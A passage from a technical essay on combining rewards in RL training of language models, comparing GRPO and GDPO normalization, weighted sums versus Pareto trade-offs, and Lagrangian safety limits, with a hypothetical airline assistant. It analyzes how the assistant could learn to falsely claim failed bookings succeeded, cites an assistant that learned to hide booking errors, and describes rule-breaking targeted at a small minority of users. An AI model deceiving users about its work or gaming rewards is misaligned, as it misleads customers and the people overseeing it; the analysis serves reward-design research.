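| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is modest compared with the improvement from training with either method, and it shrinks with the larger model. The most striking result is the 0% for the model trained without dividing by the standard deviation. It never learned the required format, even though its correctness reward during training rose about as high as GDPO's. This is surprising because removing the division seems like an easy fix, since it separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2.

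The different scales of the two rewards probably explain this. Totals differ by at most 1 in a group whose replies differ only in format, but can differ by 6 or more in a group where correctness varies. Dividing by each group's standard deviation brings these differences to a similar scale. Without the division, the update depends much less on groups that could improve the model's format than on groups that improve its correctness.

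He et al. ran the same task with a newer version of the benchmark and got mixed results. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5B model (33.8% versus 32.6%) but lower with the 3B model (35.6% versus 36.3%). They averaged over repeated tests but did not report repeated training runs, so gaps of about one point could come from chance differences in training.

They attribute both methods' weaknesses to the model learning different signals at different speeds. In their runs, the correctness reward leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward was only starting to rise. From then on, differences in correctness were mostly noise. They therefore recalculate the weights for every batch, in proportion to each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that has stopped varying gets less weight. Adding this to GDPO raised the 3B model's score to 36.6%, the best of any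 method they tried at that size, and increased computing time by less than 3%. A developer can multiply these changing weights by fixed ones that reflect priorities.

The case for normalizing each reward separately is stronger when their scales differ widely. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without using correct answers. They instead rewarded agreement among a model's sampled answers and the model's confidence in its own text. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, but the confidence score isn't limited to that range. When they added the scores before normalizing, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the update as agreement, and accuracy fell.

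In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they rewarded a model for both correctness and speed. A correctness score of −1 or 1 outweighed the small differences in speed, so many replies ended up with nearly the same advantage. When the two rewards were not normalized separately, training was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak.

These results make GDPO a reasonable choice for the travel assistant, whose success check is a yes-or-no test and whose satisfaction score is a continuous prediction. They provide little evidence about safety, because none of the experiments included a rare and serious violation such as a disclosure of data. Under GDPO, a reply that discloses data has a normalized safety cost of 1.73 if it is the only one to do so in a group of four, and 3.87 if it is the only one in a group of 16. The penalty for each disclosure therefore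 grows as disclosures become rarer within a group. A developer may want this, but does not choose how fast the penalty grows.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

A developer can't reach some policies with any choice of weights. Suppose the airline can train three versions of its assistant and measures each version's average user satisfaction and task success, leaving safety aside.

| Policy | Success | Satisfaction |
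|---|---|---|
| Rebooks at once, with little explanation | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Talks everything through and often runs out of time | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Balances the two | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A policy is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves one signal without making another worse, and the scores of all such policies form the Pareto front. All three policies are Pareto optimal, because none is at least as good as another on both signals. An airline could sensibly prefer the balanced policy, because each of the others does badly on something that matters.

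No weighted sum will ever select it. For any weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and not both zero, the three policies score

- 0.90w₁ + 0.30w₂ for rebooking at once
- 0.30w₁ + 0.90w₂ for talking everything through
- 0.55w₁ + 0.55w₂ for the balanced policy

The average of the first two scores is 0.60w₁ + 0.60w₂, which is higher than the balanced policy's score. The larger of the two scores is at least as high as their average, so at least one of the extreme policies beats the balanced one, whatever the weights.

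On a graph with success on one axis and satisfaction on the other, the balanced policy lies below the straight line joining the two extremes. A weighted sum can select only policies on or above such lines. If the balanced policy scored 0.65 on both signals, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum whenever success had between about 42% and 58% of the total weight.

Researchers outside AI knew of the problem long before language models. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examined it in engineering design, where weighted sums were a standard way to map possible compromises. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) brought the criticism to reinforcement learning, using three test problems with known Pareto fronts. *Limitations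 of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) found that methods that reduce several rewards to one number often approximate the Pareto front poorly. Weighted sums are still by far the most popular such method, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### When mixing policies helps

The airline can also flip a coin for each customer to choose between the two extreme policies. Average success and average satisfaction are then both 0.60, which is higher than the balanced policy achieves on either measure. If the airline can mix policies this way, the balanced policy is no longer Pareto optimal, so the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

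*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that mixtures of policies that are best for some set of weights can match or beat every other policy on average. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) includes a proof that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy once policies may act at random. Randomness isn't always necessary. In an example in the survey, adapted from White (1982), three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Alternating between the first two gives a long-run average of 1.5 on each objective, which beats always taking the third.

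A language model already draws its replies at random, so in principle it can learn such a mixture. This weakens the objection to weighted sums but doesn't remove it.

One difficulty is that the weights do not determine the mixture of behaviours. With equal weights, rebooking at once, talking everything through and every mixture of the two score the same. If success has 51% of the weight, rebooking at once scores 0.606, the even mixture 0.600 and talking everything through 0.594, so the best policy is always to rebook at once. If a developer tried success weights from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, the best policy would be to talk everything through at each weight below 50% and to rebook at once at each weight above it. A penalty on drift from the reference model can make this switch more gradual, but the compromise then depends partly on the reference model.

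Mixing also helps only if the airline cares about averages, because half of its customers would get curt service that usually works and the other half would get sympathetic service that usually fails. The balanced policy is still better if every customer should get a reasonable chance of a booking and a civil conversation. The survey similarly notes that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

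Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights limit language models because the scores depend on the network's parameters in complicated ways, so training may not find a good mixture even if one exists. In their math experiments, a method that changed the weights during training found better combinations of accuracy, brevity and clarity than three sets of fixed weights did. This doesn't show that the fixed weights did worse because some trade-offs were unreachable. Lu and colleagues also point out that training with fixed weights wastes effort on objectives the model has already mastered, and changing the weights would reduce that waste even if every trade-off were reachable.

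A developer who wants the balanced policy itself can replace the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff function, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends. It scores a policy mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. With a target of 1 on both signals and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfall is 0.70 for each extreme policy and 0.45 for the balanced one, so the balanced policy scores best. The calculation has to use the policy's average scores, because taking the largest shortfall in each conversation and then averaging can give a different answer. Setting a minimum for one signal and maximizing the other also works. If the airline requires average satisfaction of at least 0.5 and then maximizes success, the balanced policy is the best of the three.

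## Why a satisfaction term with a small weight can still dominate

A developer who distrusts a satisfaction score may give it a weight of 0.1 or 0.05 in the objective's weighted sum, expecting it to have little influence. This is its nominal weight. Its effective weight, the share of the training signal it supplies, can be many times larger.

One way to measure the satisfaction term's effective weight is by its share of the variance in the replies' advantages. If satisfaction accounts for 40% of that variance, its effective weight is about 40%. This is an approximation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) points out that the size of an update also depends on the policy's gradients, clipping and the drift penalty.

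A satisfaction term's influence on training can differ from its assigned weight for several reasons. The effects of spread, ties and indifference follow from algebra, and training experiments support the results for spread and ties. Experiments also show that a reward can keep most of its effect when its weight falls, perhaps because it is easy to earn. Overlap between reward models is a conjectured cause, and the effect of coverage follows mostly from counting prompts.

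### Spread

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reply's total, so only differences between replies count. A term that adds 5 to every reply has no influence. A term with a small weight can have a large influence if its scores vary widely. When two signals are independent, the variance of their weighted sum is

(w₁σ₁)² + (w₂σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Each term's pull is therefore its weight times its spread.

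Suppose the airline replaces its thumbs-up predictor with a general reward model whose scores have no fixed range and a standard deviation of 3. The objective weights success at 0.9 and satisfaction at 0.1. Success is scored 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Variance from success | Variance from satisfaction | Satisfaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.203 | 0.01 × 9 = 0.090 | 31% |
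| 95% | 0.81 × 0.0475 = 0.038 | 0.01 × 9 = 0.090 | 70% |

The weights are the same in both rows. Satisfaction's share grows because success varies little when the policy nearly always succeeds, so satisfaction's effective weight rises as training raises the pass rate. With the original predictor, whose scores run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 would give satisfaction a share of only 0.2% at the lower pass rate and 1% at the higher one.

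Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct the imbalance, because it divides every term by the same number and leaves their relative weights unchanged. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this number depends on the variances of the rewards and the correlations between them, and that one large-scale reward can dominate it. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's advantages correlate more strongly with rewards of higher variance, and illustrates this with two simulated rewards whose variances are 1 and 5. If such rewards are independent and have equal weights, the second accounts for five-sixths of the total reward's variance.

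Joarder and colleagues measured this effect in two training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with equal weights on their agreement and confidence scores. The runs differed only in when normalization took place. At each step, they calculated how strongly each score pushed on the model's token probabilities. When they added the scores before normalizing, the push from confidence was 10 to 20 times as strong as the push from agreement throughout training. When they normalized each score first, the two were about equal.

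The difference affected accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the scores added first, accuracy peaked at 69.4% and had fallen to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at that step. Balancing the two scores through the weights alone would have required a weight on confidence 10 to 20 times smaller than the weight on agreement. These were single runs on a small model, and neither score measured user satisfaction, so the size of the accuracy loss may not carry over. But the imbalance follows from the formula and would arise with any two scores whose spreads differ that much.

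A large weight also achieves little if the scores barely vary. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reward with 60% of its weight on correct syntax produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward. The paper attributes this to the model's outputs already having similar syntax, so that comparisons within a group gave little information. That explanation is tentative, and the same weights partly steered a Qwen model but failed completely with a Llama model.

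### Ties

A tied group is a group of replies that all pass, or all fail, the success check. In such a group GRPO removes the satisfaction weight altogether. Let c be the success score that all the replies share and sᵢ the satisfaction score of reply i, and suppose no reply breaks a safety rule. The total for reply i is w₁c + w₂sᵢ, and the group's mean is w₁c + w₂s̄, where s̄ is the mean satisfaction score. The difference between them is w₂(sᵢ − s̄). The standard deviation of the totals is w₂σₛ, where σₛ is the standard deviation of the satisfaction scores, so

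Aᵢ = w₂(sᵢ − s̄) / (w₂σₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

If four correct bookings have satisfaction scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the satisfaction weight is 0.5, their total rewards differ from the mean by −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.112. With a weight of 0.05, the differences and the standard deviation are all one-tenth as large. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation therefore gives the same advantages with either weight, namely −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

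Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is only approximate, but this makes little practical difference. With a constant of 0.0001, the satisfaction weight in this example would have to fall to about 0.00045 before the advantages halved.

The cancellation is an extreme case of the rescaling that GRPO applies to every group. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains models to plan safe trajectories, describes GRPO's division as a hidden weight of 1/σ on each group, so a group whose total rewards vary one-tenth as much as another's gets ten times the weight. The paper warns that this can distort training when developers use the scale of the rewards to express priorities, as they do when they give satisfaction a small weight.

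Ties become common as the policy improves. If the policy writes n independent replies to a prompt and each passes with probability p, the probability of a tie, where all replies pass or all fail, is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight replies, 0.8% of groups tie at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 85% at 98%. These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. If the policy passes half of its prompts 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the overall pass rate is 50% but 85% of groups tie.

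Training experiments have shown the consequences with reply length in place of satisfaction. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) trained models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 minus a length penalty of up to α. If every reply in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest reply then has an advantage of √3 (about 1.73) for any α.

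When Arora and Zanette trained with this division, replies shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. They left the division out of their main experiments, where α worked as intended. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.4 made replies progressively shorter, with a growing loss of accuracy. With α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on a math benchmark and lost about 1% in accuracy.

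A tie-breaker can also be useful. Gwak and Ritter gave a small Qwen model a reward of +1 for matching the majority answer among its own replies and −1 otherwise, then adjusted the reward of each majority reply by at most 0.05, based on patterns in the model's uncertainty. In unanimous groups every reply earned +1, so the adjustment alone determined the advantages. Average accuracy on four math and science benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher with the adjustment than without it, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from unanimous groups.

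If the travel assistant's eight tied replies are all correct bookings, a developer may be glad for the satisfaction term to favor the most pleasant one, but if all eight are failed bookings, the same calculation makes the most pleasing failure more likely, with advantages just as large.

A single reply that breaks the tie restores the weight's influence, though not always enough. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when 15 of 16 replies are correct, longer correct replies can still get negative advantages. With success and satisfaction, a correct reply gets a negative advantage if

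w₂(s̄ − sᵢ) > w₁(1 − p)

where p is now the pass rate within the group. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and one failure among 16 replies, a correct booking needs to fall only 0.125 below the group's average satisfaction for training to make it less likely. With a satisfaction weight of 0.05 it would have to fall 1.25 below, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. *SmartThinker* (2026) uses a similar inequality to recalculate its length coefficient during training. The largest coefficient that never penalizes a correct reply shrinks in proportion to the error rate.

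GDPO largely prevents the cancellation because it normalizes each reward before applying the weights. The four correct bookings above have satisfaction advantages of ±0.067 and ±0.022 at a weight of 0.05, and ten times as much at 0.5. GDPO's final step divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which rescales tied and untied groups by the same factor. For a single reward that varies in only M of the batch's B groups, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates that this step multiplies the advantages by √(B/M), or about 2.6 when 15 groups in 100 vary. The satisfaction weight cancels again only if every group in the batch is tied.

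The next table compares the two methods for groups of eight, with weights of 0.9 on success and 0.1 on satisfaction. It assumes that satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group and is unrelated to success. Because that spread is small, nearly all of satisfaction's influence under GRPO comes from groups in which all eight responses tie on success.

| Pass rate | Tied groups | Effective weight of satisfaction, GRPO | Effective weight of satisfaction, GDPO |
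|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 43% | 2% |
| 98% | 85% | 85% | 8% |

The GDPO figures still rise because success contributes nothing when all responses in a group tie on it. *JudgePanel* (2026) treats this as a flaw in fixed weights, since the weight on a reward that no longer varies goes unused when it could go to harder rewards. GDPO also still magnifies noise, as He and colleagues found, but then multiplies it by 0.1, whereas GRPO leaves it at full size.

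### Indifference

When a booking fails, the success check and the safety cost are the same whether the travel assistant falsely claims success or honestly reports the failure, but the satisfaction score is 0.7 higher for the false claim. The false claim therefore gains 0.7 times the satisfaction weight, which is 0.35 at a weight of 0.5, 0.035 at 0.05 and 0.0007 at 0.001. No other term offsets this gain, so a policy that maximizes the weighted sum makes the false claim at any positive weight.

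A small weight can slow the policy's progress toward that outcome, and a penalty on drift can stop it short. For an objective that maximizes average reward minus β times the drift, a standard result gives the best policy exactly. Relative to the reference model, it multiplies the odds of a false claim over an honest report by

exp(0.7w₂ / β)

Suppose the reference model makes the false claim in 1% of such cases. With the drift penalty β at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a satisfaction weight of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 2.4, and the assistant makes the claim about 2.4% of the time. A weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 6,300, and the assistant makes the claim 98% of the time. With β at 0.001, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the assistant makes the claim almost always, even at a weight of 0.05. A small weight therefore protects against the false claim here only if β is large enough relative to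 that weight.

GRPO removes much of that protection. When the booking system returns an error, every reply fails the success check, so the replies in the group all tie on task success. If one reply in eight makes the false claim and the others admit the failure, the false claim gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest reply gets −0.38. These advantages don't depend on the satisfaction weight, or even on the size of the gap in satisfaction.

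This algebraic argument doesn't predict how quickly a real model would learn to lie. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to hide booking errors when user feedback was its main reward, so their experiment doesn't settle what happens when feedback has a small weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training agents, describes a related failure. The reward was a weighted sum that added terms for correctness and for grounding answers in evidence, and subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. This produced better behavior than rewarding correctness alone, but the grounding term and penalties applied whether or not the answer was correct, and the model learned to exploit that.

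### Ease

A policy may also improve first on whatever is easiest to improve. The most direct evidence comes from the GDPO experiments, in which Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on math problems with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a reply of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. The table shows the share of replies over this limit, first averaged over five math benchmarks and then on AIME, the hardest of them.

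| Weight on length | GRPO, average | GDPO, average | GRPO, AIME | GDPO, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2% | 54.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behavior. Overlong replies clearly became more common only at 0.25, and even then the model had eliminated nearly all of them.

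Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. Their training curves for a smaller model fit this account. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first and recovered later. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because the results under GDPO, where the weight doesn't cancel, were almost as flat as those under GRPO.

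The sweep doesn't prove that ease was the cause. It had no run with a weight of 0, and training cut off all replies at 8,000 tokens, which could have shortened them without any length reward. Arora and Zanette saw replies get shorter on two math benchmarks even when they set the length penalty to zero. The two rewards may also have conflicted only rarely, because most problems don't need 4,000 tokens. The weight seemed to matter more on AIME, where the rewards conflicted more. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy was 55.4% before training, 50.2% after training with a length weight of 1, and 53.3% with a weight of 0.25.

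The result carries over to satisfaction only in part. Satisfaction could well be the easier reward to earn, because a warmer tone takes a few changes of wording, whereas finding and booking the right flight takes a series of correct steps. But the length reward is an exact test that stops affecting training once every reply is short enough. A predicted satisfaction score is graded, can contain errors and may keep rising throughout training, so it could affect training for longer. The experiment is good evidence that halving a weight may change little, but the lowest weight it tested was a quarter of the weight on correctness, so it gives no direct evidence about a weight of 0.05.

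### Overlap

Other parts of the objective, besides the satisfaction term, may also reward an agreeable tone. If human judges who compare replies for helpfulness also prefer warmth, a reward model trained on their choices would learn some of that preference. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts correlated positively with helpfulness scores, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish that tone was the common factor.

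Suppose the satisfaction and helpfulness scores overlap, so that a warmer tone raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.4. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the warmer tone earns 0.1 from satisfaction and 0.2 from helpfulness. The total is three times what the satisfaction term contributes alone, and setting that term's weight to zero would remove only a third of the incentive.

When two rewards are correlated, neither GRPO nor GDPO corrects for counting their shared part twice. The correlation increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, but this reduces the influence of every reward in the group equally. GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale but still double-counts the shared part. Small changes can also combine in ways that can't be seen from any single weight, as OpenAI suspected had happened in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

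### Coverage

No success check applies to an open question, such as whether Lisbon is pleasant in March, so the success term is the same for every reply. The group of replies therefore behaves like one tied on success, and the satisfaction weight cancels under GRPO.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 training prompts are open questions of this kind and 40 are booking requests with a pass rate of 90%. With eight replies per prompt, about 17 of the 40 booking groups are also tied on task success. If no reply breaks a safety rule, satisfaction alone determines the advantages in 77 of the 100 groups, at any positive weight. Under GDPO, with weights of 0.9 for task success and 0.1 for satisfaction, the effective weight of satisfaction would be about 5%.

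This part of the argument is only counting, but how far what a model learns on open questions carries over to booking tasks is a conjecture. A nominal weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of prompts behind it, including the weight of 0.1 that Meta gave predicted hearts in one run.

### When a small weight stays small

To keep satisfaction from dominating, its weight multiplied by its spread within groups has to stay well below the same product for success. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 helps, but the developer still needs to track both products throughout training because the spread of success shrinks as the policy improves.

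Ties need a separate remedy. Leaving out the division, as Arora and Zanette did, lets the weight take effect in tied groups but does not correct differences in scale. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model trained without the division never learned the required format. GDPO handles both scale and ties, as long as success still varies in a reasonable share of groups.

Another option is to discard tied groups. *APR* (2026), which penalizes redundant reasoning, notes that a GRPO variant called DAPO avoids the cancellation by excluding groups whose replies are all correct. The filter must use only the success check, because eight correct replies with different satisfaction scores have different totals and would not count as tied. Discarding these groups also removes the training signal that favors the most pleasant of several correct bookings. A narrower fix is to give the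 secondary reward only to correct replies. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows that with a length reward of this kind, the advantages become zero when every reply is wrong.

Open questions need a limit too, which under GRPO means a smaller share of the training prompts or smaller advantages after normalization.

None of these measures removes the incentive to claim a booking that doesn't exist. Removing it requires a term that penalizes the false claim, and a small satisfaction weight reduces the penalty needed. If a check catches every false claim, a penalty of 0.035 is enough to cancel the gain at a satisfaction weight of 0.05, compared with 0.35 at a weight of 0.5.

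An unreliable check is much weaker under GRPO. In the earlier group of eight failed bookings with one false claim, the false claim gets an advantage of −2.65 if the check catches it and the penalty outweighs the gain, and +2.65 if the check misses it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the penalty, so a check that catches only one false claim in ten leaves an average advantage of about +2.1, however severe the penalty. Without the division, a penalty above 0.35 would make the false claim unprofitable on average at a satisfaction weight of 0.05. Under GDPO, the penalty would need a weight above 0.5 to do the same.

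## Setting a floor for safety

A fixed penalty works only if the developer knows roughly how much reward a violation brings. The 0.035 penalty that cancels the gain from a false claim came from two invented satisfaction scores, and a real airline would have to estimate both. With a safety floor, the developer instead sets how many violations are acceptable, and training adjusts the penalty to keep the policy within that limit.

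Let R be the weighted sum of success and satisfaction, and C the safety cost. The policy should

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over prompts and replies. If C is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, E[C] is the violation rate, and d = 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of conversations. How large d should be is a judgment about harm that the method leaves to the developer. Problems of this form belong to constrained reinforcement learning, which researchers developed for systems such as robots and self-driving cars before anyone applied it to language models.

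### A weight that training finds for itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a reward and has no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian method moves the condition into the reward by means of a multiplier, λ, which is never negative:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to E[R]. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest expected reward among those within the limit.

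Training approximates this contest by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on R − λC. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy and drops out.
2. Hold the policy fixed and adjust λ to reduce L. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − E[C], so with a step size of η the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

The policy update is the same as in ordinary weighted-sum training, except that the multiplier λ replaces the safety weight w₃. Training adjusts λ automatically, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when violations are below the limit.

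Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that when the objective includes a drift penalty, raising λ never raises the best policy's expected cost, so a binary search can find the right λ. They use this to choose among a frozen model's replies, but the result concerns the same objective that training maximizes. They describe the final λ as a shadow price for harmfulness, an economics term for the gain per unit from slightly loosening a limit. At a λ of 0.07, relaxing the limit from 1% to 2% would raise the average reward by about 0.0007.

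If the final λ is above zero, the expected cost equals the limit exactly. In that case, the highest-reward policy that meets a 1% limit on violations has a violation rate of exactly 1%.

### The travel assistant's multiplier

Suppose the airline counts false claims as violations alongside disclosures, and sets the satisfaction weight to 0.1. The 0.7 satisfaction gap between a false claim and an honest report becomes 0.07 after weighting. The limit on violations is 1%, the policy makes false claims in 15% of conversations, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. Each update adds 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.01) = 0.014 to λ.

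| Updates | Multiplier | Net gain from a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.084 | −0.014 |

After five updates, the gain is gone. The table uses a constant violation rate of 15%, though the rate would probably rise at first because false claims are still rewarded.

After lying stops increasing the policy's net reward, λ keeps rising until the violation rate falls to the 1% limit. If the rate takes ten updates to fall evenly from 15% to 1%, it averages about 7 percentage points above the limit, and λ rises by another 0.07 to about 0.14. λ falls much more slowly. Even with no violations, each update lowers it by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so it takes 70 updates to return to 0.07. During that time the penalty is larger than necessary, at first twice as large, and the policy may avoid honest replies that the check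 could mistake for false claims.

Once λ falls below 0.07, lying increases the training objective again and the cycle can repeat. Without a drift penalty, the best policy lies about every failed booking when λ is below 0.07 and about none when it is above. A 1% violation rate is optimal only when λ is exactly 0.07, so the rate tends to swing above and below the limit. A drift penalty makes this switch more gradual.

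A step size of 1 would overshoot, adding 0.14 in a single update when only half that is needed, while a step size of 0.01 would correct too slowly, taking 50 updates to remove the gain. Sampling noise adds to the swings. In a batch of 512 replies, a policy exactly at the limit produces about five violations, give or take two, so the measured rate often differs from 1% by nearly half a percentage point.

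Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, criticize multipliers for this delay and for their sensitivity to step size and starting value. Their method has no multiplier and trains on the reward alone while every measured cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance. Otherwise, it trains only to reduce a violated cost. An airline using this method would ignore bookings and satisfaction in any batch with too many false claims. *CRPO* proves that the excess over the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, compared with 1/T^¼ in an earlier analysis of a multiplier method. The theory covers reinforcement learning in general, under assumptions that a large language model may not meet.

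### Getting the multiplier through GRPO

GRPO can make the swings worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of a penalty. In the earlier group of eight failed bookings with one false claim, the false claim's advantage is +2.65 whenever λ is below 0.07 and −2.65 whenever it is above. The first four updates to λ therefore don't change how strongly training favors the false claim, and the sixth completely reverses its advantage.

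*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that read images and text, identifies this cancellation on harmful prompts and leaves out the division so that the multiplier can take effect. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds another problem with adding the signals before normalizing them. All the terms share one denominator, so changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the others. It therefore normalizes each signal before adding them together, as GDPO does. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for models that control robots.

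Normalizing first changes the scale of the multiplier. In the group of eight, the false claim has a normalized reward of 2.65 and a normalized cost of 2.65, so its advantage is 2.65 × (1 − λ). The policy therefore stops being rewarded for lying when λ reaches 1 instead of 0.07. At 0.014 per update, λ takes 72 updates to reach 1, so a developer who adopts this method needs to retune the step size.

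### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to training from human feedback. Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or financial crime. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could rank above another reply for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

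Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful replies would score above zero and harmless ones below. They would have preferred to require a cost of at most zero for every reply, but considered that hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They updated the multiplier from a moving average of the costs to steady it, and applied the update to its logarithm to keep it positive.

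The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Each of the three rounds collected new preference data and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also looked for prompts that made the latest model give harmful replies. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's replies on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model above Alpaca by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

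Those gains came from new data and new attacks as well as the multiplier. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The two lowest and three highest each improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the adaptive method better on both.

This is odd in theory, because a fixed penalty equal to the final multiplier has the same best policies. The adaptive method may have landed on a value between those tested, or changing the penalty during training may help the model reach a better policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, report a similar advantage with a method that learns directly from preference pairs. Less than an hour of training with an adaptive multiplier clearly improved a model they had trained with a fixed multiplier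 of 2. But the adaptive version also had extra training and a cost model that the fixed version lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

### When the average hides the violations

A limit on the average violation rate can permit severe harm to a few people. If the assistant makes false claims to 40% of a group that accounts for 2% of its users and to nobody else, the overall rate is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8%. That is below a 1% limit, so the multiplier falls. A model can learn to violate the rule only with the minority of users where doing so increases its reward.

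Graded costs allow a second kind of offsetting, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Making an already harmless reply even milder can offset the cost of a harmful one. In their example, two replies have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second reply is unsafe.

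The RePO method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every safe reply counts as zero, no matter how safe it is. The average cost can then be zero only if every reply is safe. Safe replies train the policy on helpfulness alone, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The penalty rises with each update in proportion to the remaining violations, up to a cap, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table shows the share of replies that the cost model rated safe and the share that GPT-4 rated safe. GPT-4 judged replies to a different set of prompts.

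| Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

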